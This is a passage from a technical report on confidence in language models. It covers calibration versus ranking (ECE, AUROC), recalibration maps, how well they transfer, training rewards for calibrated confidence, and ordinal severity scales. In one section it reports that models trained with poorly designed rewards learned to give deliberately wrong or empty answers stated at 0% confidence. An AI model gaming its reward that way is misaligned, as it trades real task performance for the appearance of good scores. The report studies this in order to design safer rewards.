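| Gemma3-12B, TruthfulQA | 0.640 | 67.1% | 0.262 | 0.066 | 0.085 | 0.028 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 0.655 | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 |

Platt scaling lowered ECE for 21 of the 22 pairs of model and test. The exception was Qwen2.5-14B on ARC, where ECE was already very low. The slope was positive in every fit, so scaling did not change AUROC. Isotonic regression calibrated about as well but merged an average of 20.2 different confidence values into 5.3, which leaves a user fewer cutoffs to choose from.

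Gemma3-1B's ECE fell from one of the worst in the study to 0.030, but its confidence was still almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Shen also looked for confidence cutoffs that would keep the error rate among accepted answers below 20%, with 95% certainty. Only three of the 22 pairs had one, and all three involved Qwen models with at least 7 billion parameters.

After recalibration, a useless score can have a lower ECE than a useful one. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's internal activations in words. The oracle had to name a word that the other model had learned to conceal. For an oracle based on Qwen3-8B, the AUROC was 0.840 for token probabilities and 0.516 for stated percentages. Platt scaling, fitted on a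 random half of the data, lowered the ECE of token probabilities from 0.258 to 0.018 and that of stated percentages from 0.579 to 0.009. For a useless score, Platt scaling only has to estimate the overall success rate, which is easy. AUROC is therefore a better guide than ECE to which score to use once labels are available.

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* describes a similar effect with temperature scaling. The fitted temperatures were mostly between 5 and 10, which pulled confidence down toward the average accuracy on all questions. ECE fell, but AUROC remained unsatisfactory.

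Some maps from confidence scores to probabilities do raise AUROC. In *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to turn a single score into a probability, without requiring it to preserve the ranking of the answers. They applied it to ten types of confidence score. For Ministral-3-8B on TriviaQA, ECE fell by 17 percentage points on average and AUROC rose by 3.

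These gains were mostly in scores that had ranked answers badly. The probability of the whole answer had an AUROC of 0.833 before and after. On a set of science questions, a score based on how activations change between layers rose from 0.349 to 0.651. Those two numbers add up to exactly 1, so the network had only reversed the order. This improves the ranking but adds no information to the score, and someone with labels could have done the same by reversing the score's sign.

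A map that can reverse the order of the scores can damage the ranking when labels are scarce. With eight labels from PopQA, a set of questions about obscure entities, average AUROC fell from 0.77 to about 0.26, so many of the networks must have learned the order backwards. With 128 labels, AUROC was about the same as without a map. An order-preserving map avoids this risk and seems better when there is good reason to trust the direction of the score.

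Outside language models, *CRS-Bench* (2026) tested temperature, vector, isotonic and Dirichlet scaling on medical image models. ECE fell by 54% to 77%, while AUROC changed by about 0.001 on average, although vector and Dirichlet scaling can reorder the cases.

Changing the prompt also leaves the model fixed, but it changes the answers. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) gave models the right answer to each question along with three plausible wrong ones. GPT-4o's accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, rose from 35% to 73%, and its ECE fell from 0.450 to 0.037. These changes are close in size (38 and 41 percentage points), so most of the improvement in calibration probably came from higher accuracy. The method requires a list that is sure to contain the right answer, which someone with an open question doesn't have.

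### Maps that differ between groups

A map can keep the order within each group of questions and still change the order overall. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of questions in four sets:

| Questions | Confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 90% | 60% |
| Hard | 80% | 20% |
| Easy | 70% | 90% |
| Easy | 60% | 70% |

Within both the hard and the easy questions, the model's more confident answers are more often right. But AUROC across all the questions is only 0.37, because the model is more confident on the hard ones. Fitting a separate map for each group replaces each confidence with the share of that group's answers at that confidence that are right. This keeps the order within each group and raises overall AUROC to 0.79. A single order-preserving map could not do this, since it would never move a score of 70% above one of 90%.

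The added information is the group each question belongs to. This helps a user decide which questions to check, but not which of several answers to the same question to accept. Each group also needs its own labels or a substitute for them.

Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, found such a substitute for search results. An LLM judge compares documents that might answer a query, and a statistical model turns the comparisons into a score for each document. These scores can't be compared across queries, because adding 3 to every document's score for one query would leave the comparisons between those documents unchanged. A score of 2 can therefore mean a useful document for one query and a useless one for another.

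To create a common scale, the judge also checks each document against five yes-or-no criteria, which range from being on topic to treating the topic in depth. Each query then gets its own map:

calibrated score = τ × comparison score + α

where τ is positive and both numbers are specific to the query. The probability that a document meets a criterion depends on its calibrated score and on two numbers for the criterion, its difficulty and how sharply it separates documents. These two numbers are the same for every query. If a query's documents pass many criteria, its α rises, and if small differences in comparison score go with large differences in passing, so does its τ. This approach comes from item response theory, which puts test-takers on one scale by their answers to shared questions.

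On 13 search benchmarks, the calibration error fell from 0.371 for the raw scores to 0.017. But that figure compares predicted passes with the judge's own answers to the criteria, which were also used to fit the maps. Against 7,080 grades from 46 human annotators, the error was 0.054, which is still low.

Recalibration also improved the overall ranking, measured against human grades. The correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade rose from 0.538 to 0.795. When documents from all queries were pooled, the correlation between their individual scores and human grades rose from 0.64–0.69 to 0.75–0.83, depending on the benchmark collection. The order within each query did not change, because τ is positive, so the improvement came from making scores comparable across queries.

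A calibrator can also use extra information specific to each answer. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) studied panels of models that answer together. Recalibrating the share of the panel that agreed lowered ECE from 0.180 to 0.070. A calibrator that also used information about how the agreement had formed lowered it to 0.056 and had an AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.735 for the best earlier trained method.

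### New tasks, languages and models

A calibration map can fail on new data even if the ranking is as good as before. Suppose half of the answers in the labelled data are right, and the map correctly gives some answers an 80% chance of being right, or odds of 4. On harder questions, only 20% of answers are right, but right and wrong answers each have the same distribution of scores as before, so AUROC is unchanged. The overall odds of being right fall from 1 to 1/4, and the odds at every score fall by the same factor. Answers marked 80% now have odds of 1, so they are right half the time. Statisticians call this label shift, and *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that methods for correcting it exist.

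Srey and colleagues tested every combination of three question sets. These are the average ECEs for the ten scores from Ministral-3-8B:

| Map fitted on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on SciQ (science) | Tested on PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 0.271 | 0.331 | 0.353 |
| TriviaQA | 0.096 | 0.133 | 0.260 |
| SciQ | 0.126 | 0.065 | 0.167 |
| PopQA | 0.206 | 0.188 | 0.138 |

A map fitted on another question set always helped, but always less than one fitted on the same set. The starting ECEs were very high, though, so almost any map that lowered confidence would have helped.

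A map fitted on different data can worsen calibration when the raw score is already fairly well calibrated. Torrielli and colleagues fitted maps on ten secret words and tested them on ten others. For the Qwen3-8B oracle, this gave much higher ECEs than splitting the data into random halves, where the same words appear in both.

| Confidence score | ECE on new words, no map | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
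|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.172 | 0.180 | 0.128 | 0.127 |
| Agreement among 20 samples | 0.061 | 0.033 | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| Stated percentage | 0.691 | 0.354 | 0.219 | 0.217 |

When confidence was measured by agreement among samples, correcting it with Platt scaling or isotonic regression was worse than leaving it unchanged. Some words are much easier for the oracle than others, so a map fitted to the success rate on ten words was wrong about the next ten. Testing on random halves of the data therefore tends to overestimate how well a map will work on new kinds of questions.

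A correction fitted on one form of text can work less well on another. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) fitted a histogram map on normal text and applied it to the same text in capital letters. Capitals lowered the model's accuracy from 68% to 50% and raised its ECE from 0.170 to 0.260. The map fitted on normal text reduced ECE to 0.169, while one fitted on the capitalized text reduced it to 0.116. For a fine-tuned model, the map fitted on normal text achieved 38% of the improvement of one fitted on capitalized text.

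In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), calibrators trained on agreement between sampled answers instead of on labels transferred fairly well between languages on math questions. When the test language differed from the training language, their ECE averaged 0.08, compared with 0.14 for raw token probabilities. But a version that relied on token probabilities did worse than the raw probabilities when it was trained on one set of math questions and tested on another.

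Maps also transfer poorly between models. Shen found that a single temperature for all models and both tests gave an average ECE of 0.157, and one temperature per test gave 0.155. Fitting a temperature for each model on each test lowered it to 0.072. The best temperature for the same model also varied by test. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. A developer who replaces a model with a new version will probably need a new map.

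Cutoffs fail in the same way. *SCOPE* (2026) chose cutoffs for LLM judges so that at most 10% of the accepted verdicts would be wrong. When a cutoff chosen on an easy benchmark was applied to harder ones, up to 20% of the accepted verdicts were wrong. A cutoff chosen on a harder benchmark kept the error rate on the easy one between 3.5% and 6.7%, so it rejected more verdicts than necessary.

Whether ranking survives such changes better than calibration depends on what changed. In *CRS-Bench*, damaged images often made the probabilities worse but left the ranking useful. MedGemma's ECE rose by 0.113 on photographs of skin lesions, for example, but the model still ranked them well. Across 43 combinations of model and data, however, losses in ranking and calibration often occurred together (correlation 0.63).

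Ranking can also fail outright. In experiments by Srey and colleagues, the probability that Qwen3-4B assigned to its whole answer had an AUROC of 0.738 on TriviaQA, 0.701 on SciQ and 0.330 on PopQA, where wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Any order-preserving map fitted on TriviaQA would have left the PopQA answers in reversed order. Detecting the reversal requires labelled answers to the new questions.

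## Experiments that change how the model is trained

Recalibration leaves a model's answers as they are. Further training can change the answers, the confidence scores and the information those scores contain, so it can affect ranking accuracy and calibration differently.

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) compared the model's calibration before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On a subset of MMLU, GPT-4 was well calibrated before post-training and much worse calibrated afterward. The comparison covered only calibration, so it doesn't show whether the ranking of the answers also got worse.

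Post-training doesn't always have this effect. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) computed confidence from token probabilities as models sorted 500 user requests by intent. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.066, compared with 0.173 for the pretrained version. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.329 and 0.396. Post-training combines several methods, so experiments that vary one method at a time are more informative.

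### Sharpened probabilities

Xie and colleagues tested five models and found that they ranked their answers fairly well but had a high ECE. The researchers traced the high ECE to sharpening, which pushes probabilities toward 0 and 1. Confidence was close to 0 in groups of answers with low accuracy and jumped to nearly 1 once accuracy passed a certain level.

Sharpening can leave the order of the scores unchanged. For example, multiplying log-odds by 4 turns 30% into 3%, 60% into 84% and 70% into 97%. If training multiplied every score's log-odds by the same factor, temperature scaling with a single temperature could undo it.

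Xie and colleagues blame the training objective. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers with log loss, a proper scoring rule. Reinforcement learning has the model produce its own answers and makes the ones with high rewards more likely. Suppose option A is right for 70% of the questions in a group that the model can't tell apart. Average log loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 70%, but the average reward for right answers is highest when it chooses A every time.

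They then trained Qwen3-4B on the same data in three ways. One was supervised fine-tuning. Another was GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and favors those with above-average rewards. The third was DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. These are averages over seven tasks:

| Further training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
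|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

The paper's abstract says that GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of confidence, but these results are milder. GRPO left AUROC about the same and slightly lowered ECE, which Xie and colleagues attribute to higher accuracy. DPO lowered ECE but made the ranking worse. Qwen3-4B had already been trained with GRPO before the experiment, so the comparison can't show how much harm that earlier training did.

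Supervised fine-tuning improved the ranking of answers as well as the scale of their scores. On grade-school math problems, where the score was P(True), AUROC rose from 0.773 to 0.897. Temperature scaling could not have raised AUROC, because it doesn't change the order of answers ranked by a yes-or-no score. The training data included examples of judging answers, which probably explains much of the gain.

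The less sharpened scores also gave users more control over how often the system looked up documents. In a test on TriviaQA, it did so only when confidence fell below a cutoff. Raising the cutoff from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions looked up from 25% to 31% for the original model, because few of its scores lay in between. For the fine-tuned model, the share rose from 2% to 84%. At a cutoff of 70%, the fine-tuned model looked up 58% of the questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain it would have gotten from looking up all of them.

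### A reward for calibrated confidence

The usual reward for training reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the confidence a model states has no effect on its reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed this by asking the model to state a confidence q after each answer and using

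reward = z − (q − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one −q². If the answer has a chance p of being right,

expected reward = p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

If an answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is q = p, which gives an average reward of p². That is 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right and 0.09 for one with a 30% chance, so the answer most likely to be right still has the highest average reward.

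This reward is also higher when scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 10% chance on the other half. Stating those probabilities earns an average reward of 0.41. Stating 50% every time is also calibrated but earns only 0.25.

The reward needs the correctness term because, without it, a model can get the highest possible reward, 0, by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the squared-error term alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so its ECE and accuracy were both 0.

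Replacing the squared error with log loss creates a similar problem, because log loss has no upper limit. With a correctness reward of 1, an honest answer earns less than a deliberately wrong one whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. Damani and colleagues tested this with a game in which the model predicted which of five outcomes would come next, given a few earlier draws. The model trained with log loss gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time. The model trained with squared error was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, the log-loss model didn't fail in this way, but it was slightly less accurate and less well calibrated than the squared-error model.

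Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, work out which rewards are safe. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Neither honest confidence nor honest effort costs any reward if f never falls as c rises, g never rises, and

c × f′(c) + (1 − c) × g′(c) = 0 for every c, and f(c) ≥ g(c) as c approaches 0

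The equation makes the true probability of being right the best confidence to state. The inequality means that, near 0% confidence, a right answer scores at least as high as a wrong one. Doubling the weight on squared error violates the inequality, because a right answer at 0% confidence would then score −1 and a wrong one 0. Tan and colleagues found that models trained with unsafe rewards gave deliberately wrong answers to some questions in practical datasets, while models trained with safe rewards were resistant to this.

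### Results and replications

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. They trained one copy with the calibration reward and another with the ordinary correctness reward, then tested both on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions.

| Confidence score | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Other sets AUROC | Other sets ECE |
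|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, pretrained model | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Stated, correctness reward | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Token probability of the answer, correctness reward | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Separate classifier, correctness reward | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Stated, calibration reward | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The calibration reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA only slightly (62.1% compared with 63.0%) and greatly improved both the ranking and the calibration of stated confidence. But the token probabilities of the model trained only for correctness ranked the HotpotQA answers slightly better. Those probabilities therefore already contained much of the information needed to rank the answers, and fitting an order-preserving map to them might have worked about as well as the calibration reward. On the other six datasets, the calibration reward led to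 clearly better ranking than any alternative, so there it seems to have done more than rescale the model's confidence.

A low ECE on one set of questions can also be a coincidence. The model trained for correctness gave confidences between 85% and 100% on almost every question, so it looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, where it was right about 90% of the time.

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, repeated the comparison at the AI company Cohere with two of its models, trained on math problems. They also tested two other designs. In CoCA-lite, a simplified version of an earlier method, the model states its confidence before it starts reasoning and is rewarded for matching it to the share of sampled answers that are right. In CALIBER, the model states its confidence before and after reasoning. The first number is trained on the success rate for the question, and the second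 on whether that particular answer is right.

| Training | 7B: AUROC | 7B: ECE | 30B: AUROC | 30B: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.644 | 0.208 | 0.609 | 0.137 |
| Correctness reward | 0.502 | 0.211 | 0.528 | 0.162 |
| Calibration reward | 0.753 | 0.092 | 0.807 | 0.029 |
| CoCA-lite | 0.681 | 0.070 | 0.508 | 0.023 |
| CALIBER | 0.806 | 0.028 | 0.797 | 0.022 |

For the smaller model, the correctness reward left ECE almost unchanged but reduced the ranking accuracy of its stated confidence to chance, which ECE alone would not have shown. The 30B version of CoCA-lite had an excellent ECE and an AUROC near 0.5, the same pattern a model would produce by stating its average accuracy every time. Finlay and colleagues chose the best checkpoint for each method on the same 1,000 questions used for these figures, so the results are probably slightly inflated.

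Ranking carried over to new questions better than calibration did. On SimpleQA, where the 7B model was right only about 5% of the time, the calibration reward gave an ECE of 0.546 and an AUROC of 0.655. CALIBER lowered the ECE to 0.296, but AUROC rose only to 0.669.

The calibration reward can also reduce accuracy on hard questions. Finlay and colleagues' 30B model was right on 42.8% of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 59.9% after training for correctness alone. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found a similar drop on the 2024 AIME, a high-school math competition, from at least 40.0% to 32.8%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the size of this drop is uncertain. Stated confidence improved greatly on the same test, with AUROC rising from 0.556 to 0.823 and ECE falling from 0.515 to 0.224. To address the accuracy loss, the paper uses the correctness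 reward to train only the text of the answer, and the calibration reward to train only the text that states the confidence.

### Models that rarely state low confidence

Wang and colleagues, who found that reasoning models seldom state a confidence below 50%, also studied how this habit limits reinforcement learning. A model learns only from the confidence values it samples. In a simplified setting with a fixed list of possible values, the update to the weight of each value is

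update = chance of sampling the value × (its expected reward − the average reward)

Suppose a model is right 30% of the time on one kind of question, but states 95% confidence in 999 of 1,000 samples and 30% in the other. The average reward for stating 30% would be 0.42 higher than for stating 95%, yet the update toward 30% is only about 0.0004 because the model so rarely states it. If the model stated 30% in a fifth of its samples, the update would be about 160 times as large.

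After training with the calibration reward, Qwen3-8B still didn't lower its confidence enough on hard questions. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set of math problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

CalibSFT is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 answers to each question and gives each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 40% of the answers are right, the right ones get a target of 70% and the wrong ones 20%. The average target is then 40%, the same as the success rate. CalibSFT trains on equal numbers of examples at each target, so the model learns to state low confidence as well as high. It trains the model's reasoning only on right answers, to avoid teaching mistakes.

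These targets are a compromise, because a model that could identify exactly which of its answers were right should give them 100% confidence, not 70%. Reinforcement learning can correct this later. Wang and colleagues tried each stage alone and both together. They trained on math and tested on eight sets of math questions and eight sets of other questions.

| Training | Math AUROC | Math ECE | Other AUROC | Other ECE |
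|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.799 | 0.142 | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| Calibration reward only | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| Both | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.713 | 0.182 |

Outside math, CalibSFT alone nearly halved ECE but made the ranking worse. Adding the calibration reward reversed the loss in ranking. CalibSFT also improved both calibration and ranking when Wang and colleagues combined it with four other kinds of reinforcement learning. The paper says that AUROC did not rise during training with the calibration reward alone, which is hard to reconcile with the increase from 0.719 to 0.824 in its main results.

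*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reserves two tokens and uses their relative probability as the model's confidence, instead of having the model write a percentage. Training can then adjust this number directly by regression, so the model doesn't have to sample a better value first.

### Losses that train only the order

Some methods train a model to score right answers above wrong ones without giving it a target probability. A common choice is the pairwise logistic loss. For a right answer with score s and a wrong one with score s′, it is

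loss = ln(1 + e^(−(s − s′)))

If two answers have true probabilities p and p′ of being right, and exactly one of them is right, the odds that it is the first are the odds of p divided by the odds of p′. The expected loss is therefore lowest when s − s′ equals the difference between their log-odds. Adding the same number to every score leaves these differences unchanged, so the best scores are the true log-odds plus a constant that this loss can't determine.

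For example, answers with true probabilities of 80% and 50% have log-odds of 1.39 and 0. Scores of 3.39 and 2 are just as good under this loss, but they convert to probabilities of 97% and 88%. Subtracting 2 from both would calibrate them. If the model has reached the optimum, a developer who knows the overall success rate can find that offset. A real model may not reach the optimum, and its scores may then need a more flexible correction.

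The problem is worse when the loss compares only answers to the same question, because the scores for each question can then shift by a different constant without changing the loss. A single offset can no longer calibrate the scores, and the ranking across questions may also be poor.

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) use a within-question loss of this kind in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*. They first show that GRPO already behaves like a crude ranking loss, since it raises the likelihood of right answers relative to wrong ones. But GRPO gives the same weight to pairs that are already far apart in the right order as to pairs in the wrong order. The logistic loss gives a weight of about 0.05 to a pair in the right order with a gap of 3, and 0.95 to a pair in the wrong order with the same gap.

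During GRPO training, accuracy on math questions rose while within-question AUROC fell. Training with CAPO instead raised that AUROC by up to 15% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with accuracy similar to or better than GRPO's. The CAPO paper calls this an improvement in "relative calibration", which this report calls ranking accuracy. The paper doesn't measure ECE because its score, the average log-probability per token, isn't a probability of being right, so its results can't show whether better ranking helped or harmed calibration.

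A margin loss constrains probabilities even less. *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies one to stated confidence, with a penalty of max(0, m − (confidence of the right answer − confidence of the wrong one)). If the margin m is 0.2, the penalty is zero whether the right and wrong answers get 90% and 70% or 30% and 10%. This loss also compares only answers to the same question.

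*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares answers to different questions instead. It sorts recent answers by confidence and finds the largest top-ranked group whose error rate stays within a chosen limit. Raising every confidence by the same amount would not change the group, because membership depends on how an answer's confidence compares with the others.

Squared-error training is a better test of whether improving ranking worsens calibration, because it rewards both. Finlay and colleagues found some small trade-offs. On TriviaQA, for example, a 7B model trained to match each question's success rate after answering had an AUROC of 0.840 and an ECE of 0.121, while CALIBER had 0.809 and 0.082. On the math problems, however, CALIBER was best on both measures at that size. This result and the gains from adding CalibSFT to five training methods suggest that ranking and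 calibration do not generally conflict, although a particular method can improve one while worsening the other.

### Better knowledge of errors or a better scale

ECE can fall because a model's confidence is better scaled, even if its ranking doesn't improve. Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for correctness and trained it further with a squared-error reward on only the part of the response that discusses and states confidence. The model mostly learned to state lower numbers, so ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.08, while AUROC rose only from 0.50 to 0.53.

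Training on few labels can improve a model's calibration but do less for its ranking accuracy. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* compared training on labelled answers alone with EliCal, which first trains the model to predict how consistently it answers and then uses the labels. Both methods usually reached a similarly low ECE, but with few labels, training on labels alone gave a lower AUROC, probably because the model had learned little more than its average accuracy.

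A higher AUROC leaves open what the model has learned to detect. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The questions covered general academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics. The training target for each question was the probability that the original model gave to the right option. A probe read the prediction from the trained model's activations.

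The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.04 for the percentages the model stated before training and 0.73 for the trained predictions. Some of this gain may come from switching from stated percentages to a probe. Correlation, like AUROC, doesn't measure calibration.

Yax and colleagues then compared the predictions with the consistency of the model's answers, defined as

consistency = 1 − entropy of the option probabilities ÷ ln(number of options)

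Consistency is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when the model always chooses the same one. If a model gives one of four options a 97% probability and the others 1% each, its consistency is 0.88 whether the favored option is right or wrong. Its accuracy on that question is 97% in the first case and 1% in the second.

On medical questions, the trained predictions of Qwen3.5-9B had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. They were far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option, and they never fell below 25%, the level of random guessing. On arithmetic, the correlation was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. The arithmetic test was much closer to the training data than the medical test was. Its questions were multiplications by a single digit, and the training data included single-digit additions and subtractions as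 well as harder multiplications.

The same pattern appeared across individual questions. The further a question was from the training data, the more closely the predictions followed consistency rather than accuracy. Models also learned to track consistency early in training, but they learned to track accuracy later and only for familiar kinds of questions.

This kind of training can improve ranking on new topics, because consistent answers are more often right. But it helps little with mistakes that a model makes consistently. Recalibration can lower the confidence of all highly consistent answers to match their average success rate, but it can't identify which ones are wrong. Yax and colleagues tested small models that answered without reasoning, so a model that works through a problem or checks its answer may find errors that these models missed.

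## Ranking and calibration when the output is a severity level

So far, every answer has been either right or wrong. Content filters, medical triage tools and LLM judges often choose from ordered levels instead, so they can be off by one level or by several. The examples here use a harm scale with four levels: none, minor, serious and critical. Where a calculation needs numbers, the levels count as 0, 1, 2 and 3, although the step from none to minor may not be as large as the step from serious to critical.

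Suppose a classifier gives a message these probabilities: none 40%, minor 30%, serious 20% and critical 10%. Summing from critical downward gives the threshold probabilities: 10% for critical, 30% for serious or above and 60% for minor or above. These add up to 1.0, which is the mean severity when the levels are numbered 0 to 3.

### Three targets

A user might want to know a message's true severity level, the probability that the chosen level is right, or how many messages are above some cutoff.

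The best guess at the true level depends on the penalty for errors. *Unimodality-Promoting Regularized Learning for Ordinal Regression* (2026) lists three common penalties. If the penalty is the same for every wrong level, the best guess is the most likely level, which is "none". If the penalty is the number of levels by which the guess is off, the best guess is the median, which is "minor". If the penalty is the square of that number, the best guess is the level closest to the mean, which is also "minor".

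The chosen level has a 40% probability of being right if it is "none" and 30% if it is "minor". Earlier sections discussed this kind of confidence. It doesn't measure how bad an error would be, since a message marked "none" might actually be minor or critical.

To plan staffing, a moderation team needs to know the share of messages at or above a severity cutoff. If 100 messages all have the probabilities above, choosing the most likely level marks every one as harmless, but about 30 are serious or critical if the threshold probabilities are calibrated. *Regularization-Based Methods for Ordinal Quantification* (2023) treats estimating such shares as a separate task. A classifier can get the shares exactly right while assigning the levels to the wrong messages.

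### Measures of order and distance

Each threshold turns the scale into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a message is serious or above. AUROC at that threshold is the chance that a random message at or above the threshold gets a higher score than a random message below it. A four-level scale has three thresholds and therefore three AUROCs.

Concordance summarizes the order in one number, the share of pairs from different levels in which the more severe message has the higher score, with ties counting half. In *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*, Gneiting and Walz (2019) instead propose the coefficient of predictive ability, a weighted average of the AUROCs. The weight of each threshold is proportional to the number of pairs it separates. A pair of one harmless and one critical message counts three times because all three thresholds separate it.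 With two levels, the coefficient equals AUROC.

Mean absolute error is the average number of levels between the predicted and true levels. Quadratic weighted kappa uses squared distances and corrects for chance:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared distance) ÷ (average squared distance if predictions and messages were paired at random)

Weighted kappa combines errors of order and errors of level in a single score. Suppose 21 messages are divided equally between the levels "none", "minor" and "serious". One classifier rates every message one level too high. Another swaps the ratings of three "none" messages with those of three "minor" ones, and the ratings of three other "minor" messages with those of three "serious" ones.

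| Classifier | Accuracy | Spearman's correlation | Mean absolute error | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one level too high | 0% | 1 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Twelve messages swapped | 43% | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both classifiers have the same kappa. Lowering every rating by one level would make the top classifier perfect, but no relabelling of the levels can fix the other. Reporting a measure of order alongside a measure of distance distinguishes these two faults. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* uses Spearman's correlation for order and mean absolute error for distance.

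The ranked probability score judges the whole set of probabilities:

ranked probability score = sum over thresholds of (threshold probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the true level is at or above the threshold and 0 otherwise

The ranked probability score, averaged over messages, is the sum of the Brier scores for each threshold. If the message with threshold probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% is serious, its score is 0.4² + 0.7² + 0.1², or 0.66. If it is critical, its score is 1.46. Lower scores are better, and stating the true probabilities gives the best expected score. Each Brier score also splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty as before, so the split can show which thresholds have poor calibration or resolution.

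### Calibration of levels, thresholds and means

The strictest definition requires that, among messages with the same four probabilities, each level occurs as often as stated. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, call this auto-calibration and point out that it is hard to check unless the outcome is yes or no. With four levels, few messages share exactly the same probabilities. Researchers therefore usually check something weaker:

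- Top-level calibration: when the most likely level has probability *p*, it is right a fraction *p* of the time.
- Threshold calibration: among messages with probability *p* of reaching a given level, a fraction *p* reach it, and this holds for every level.
- Mean calibration: messages with a stated mean severity of *m* have a true average severity of *m*.

Auto-calibration implies all three, but each can hold when the other two fail. Suppose a classifier gives every message probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% for severity levels 0 to 3. If the true shares are 40%, 20%, 10% and 30%, the probability of the most likely level is calibrated, but critical messages are three times as common as stated and the mean severity is 1.3 instead of 1.0. Resin and colleagues give a similar example with three classes. If the true shares are 50%, 25%, 0% and 25%, the mean is right but every threshold probability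 is wrong.

Threshold calibration, which Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting (2019) introduced in *Isotonic Distributional Regression*, can also hold without the other forms of calibration. The following example has four groups of equal size and no critical messages.

| Stated chance of minor or above | Stated chance of serious | True chance of minor or above | True chance of serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 70% | 20% |
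| 60% | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| 80% | 20% | 90% | 20% |
| 80% | 40% | 70% | 40% |

Averaged over the two groups, messages with a stated 60% chance of being minor or above reach that level 60% of the time, and every other stated threshold probability also matches the observed frequency. But the messages in the top row have a stated mean of 0.8 and a true mean of 0.9. In the third row, the most likely level is minor, with a stated probability of 60% and a true probability of 70%.

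Someone who escalates every message with more than a 10% chance of being serious or above needs that probability to be calibrated near 10%. A low ECE for the chosen level doesn't guarantee this.

Some work on ordered outputs uses "calibration" to mean putting outputs in the right order. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine language models samples from probability distributions and asked them to choose one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". Their calibration score is higher when stronger phrases go with higher probabilities, and lower when a model leaves phrases unused. A model that used all seven in order but called 45% "likely" and everything from 65% up "virtually certain" could get a perfect score. The miscalibration they report is therefore mostly poor ranking, as this report uses the term.

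### A separate map for each threshold

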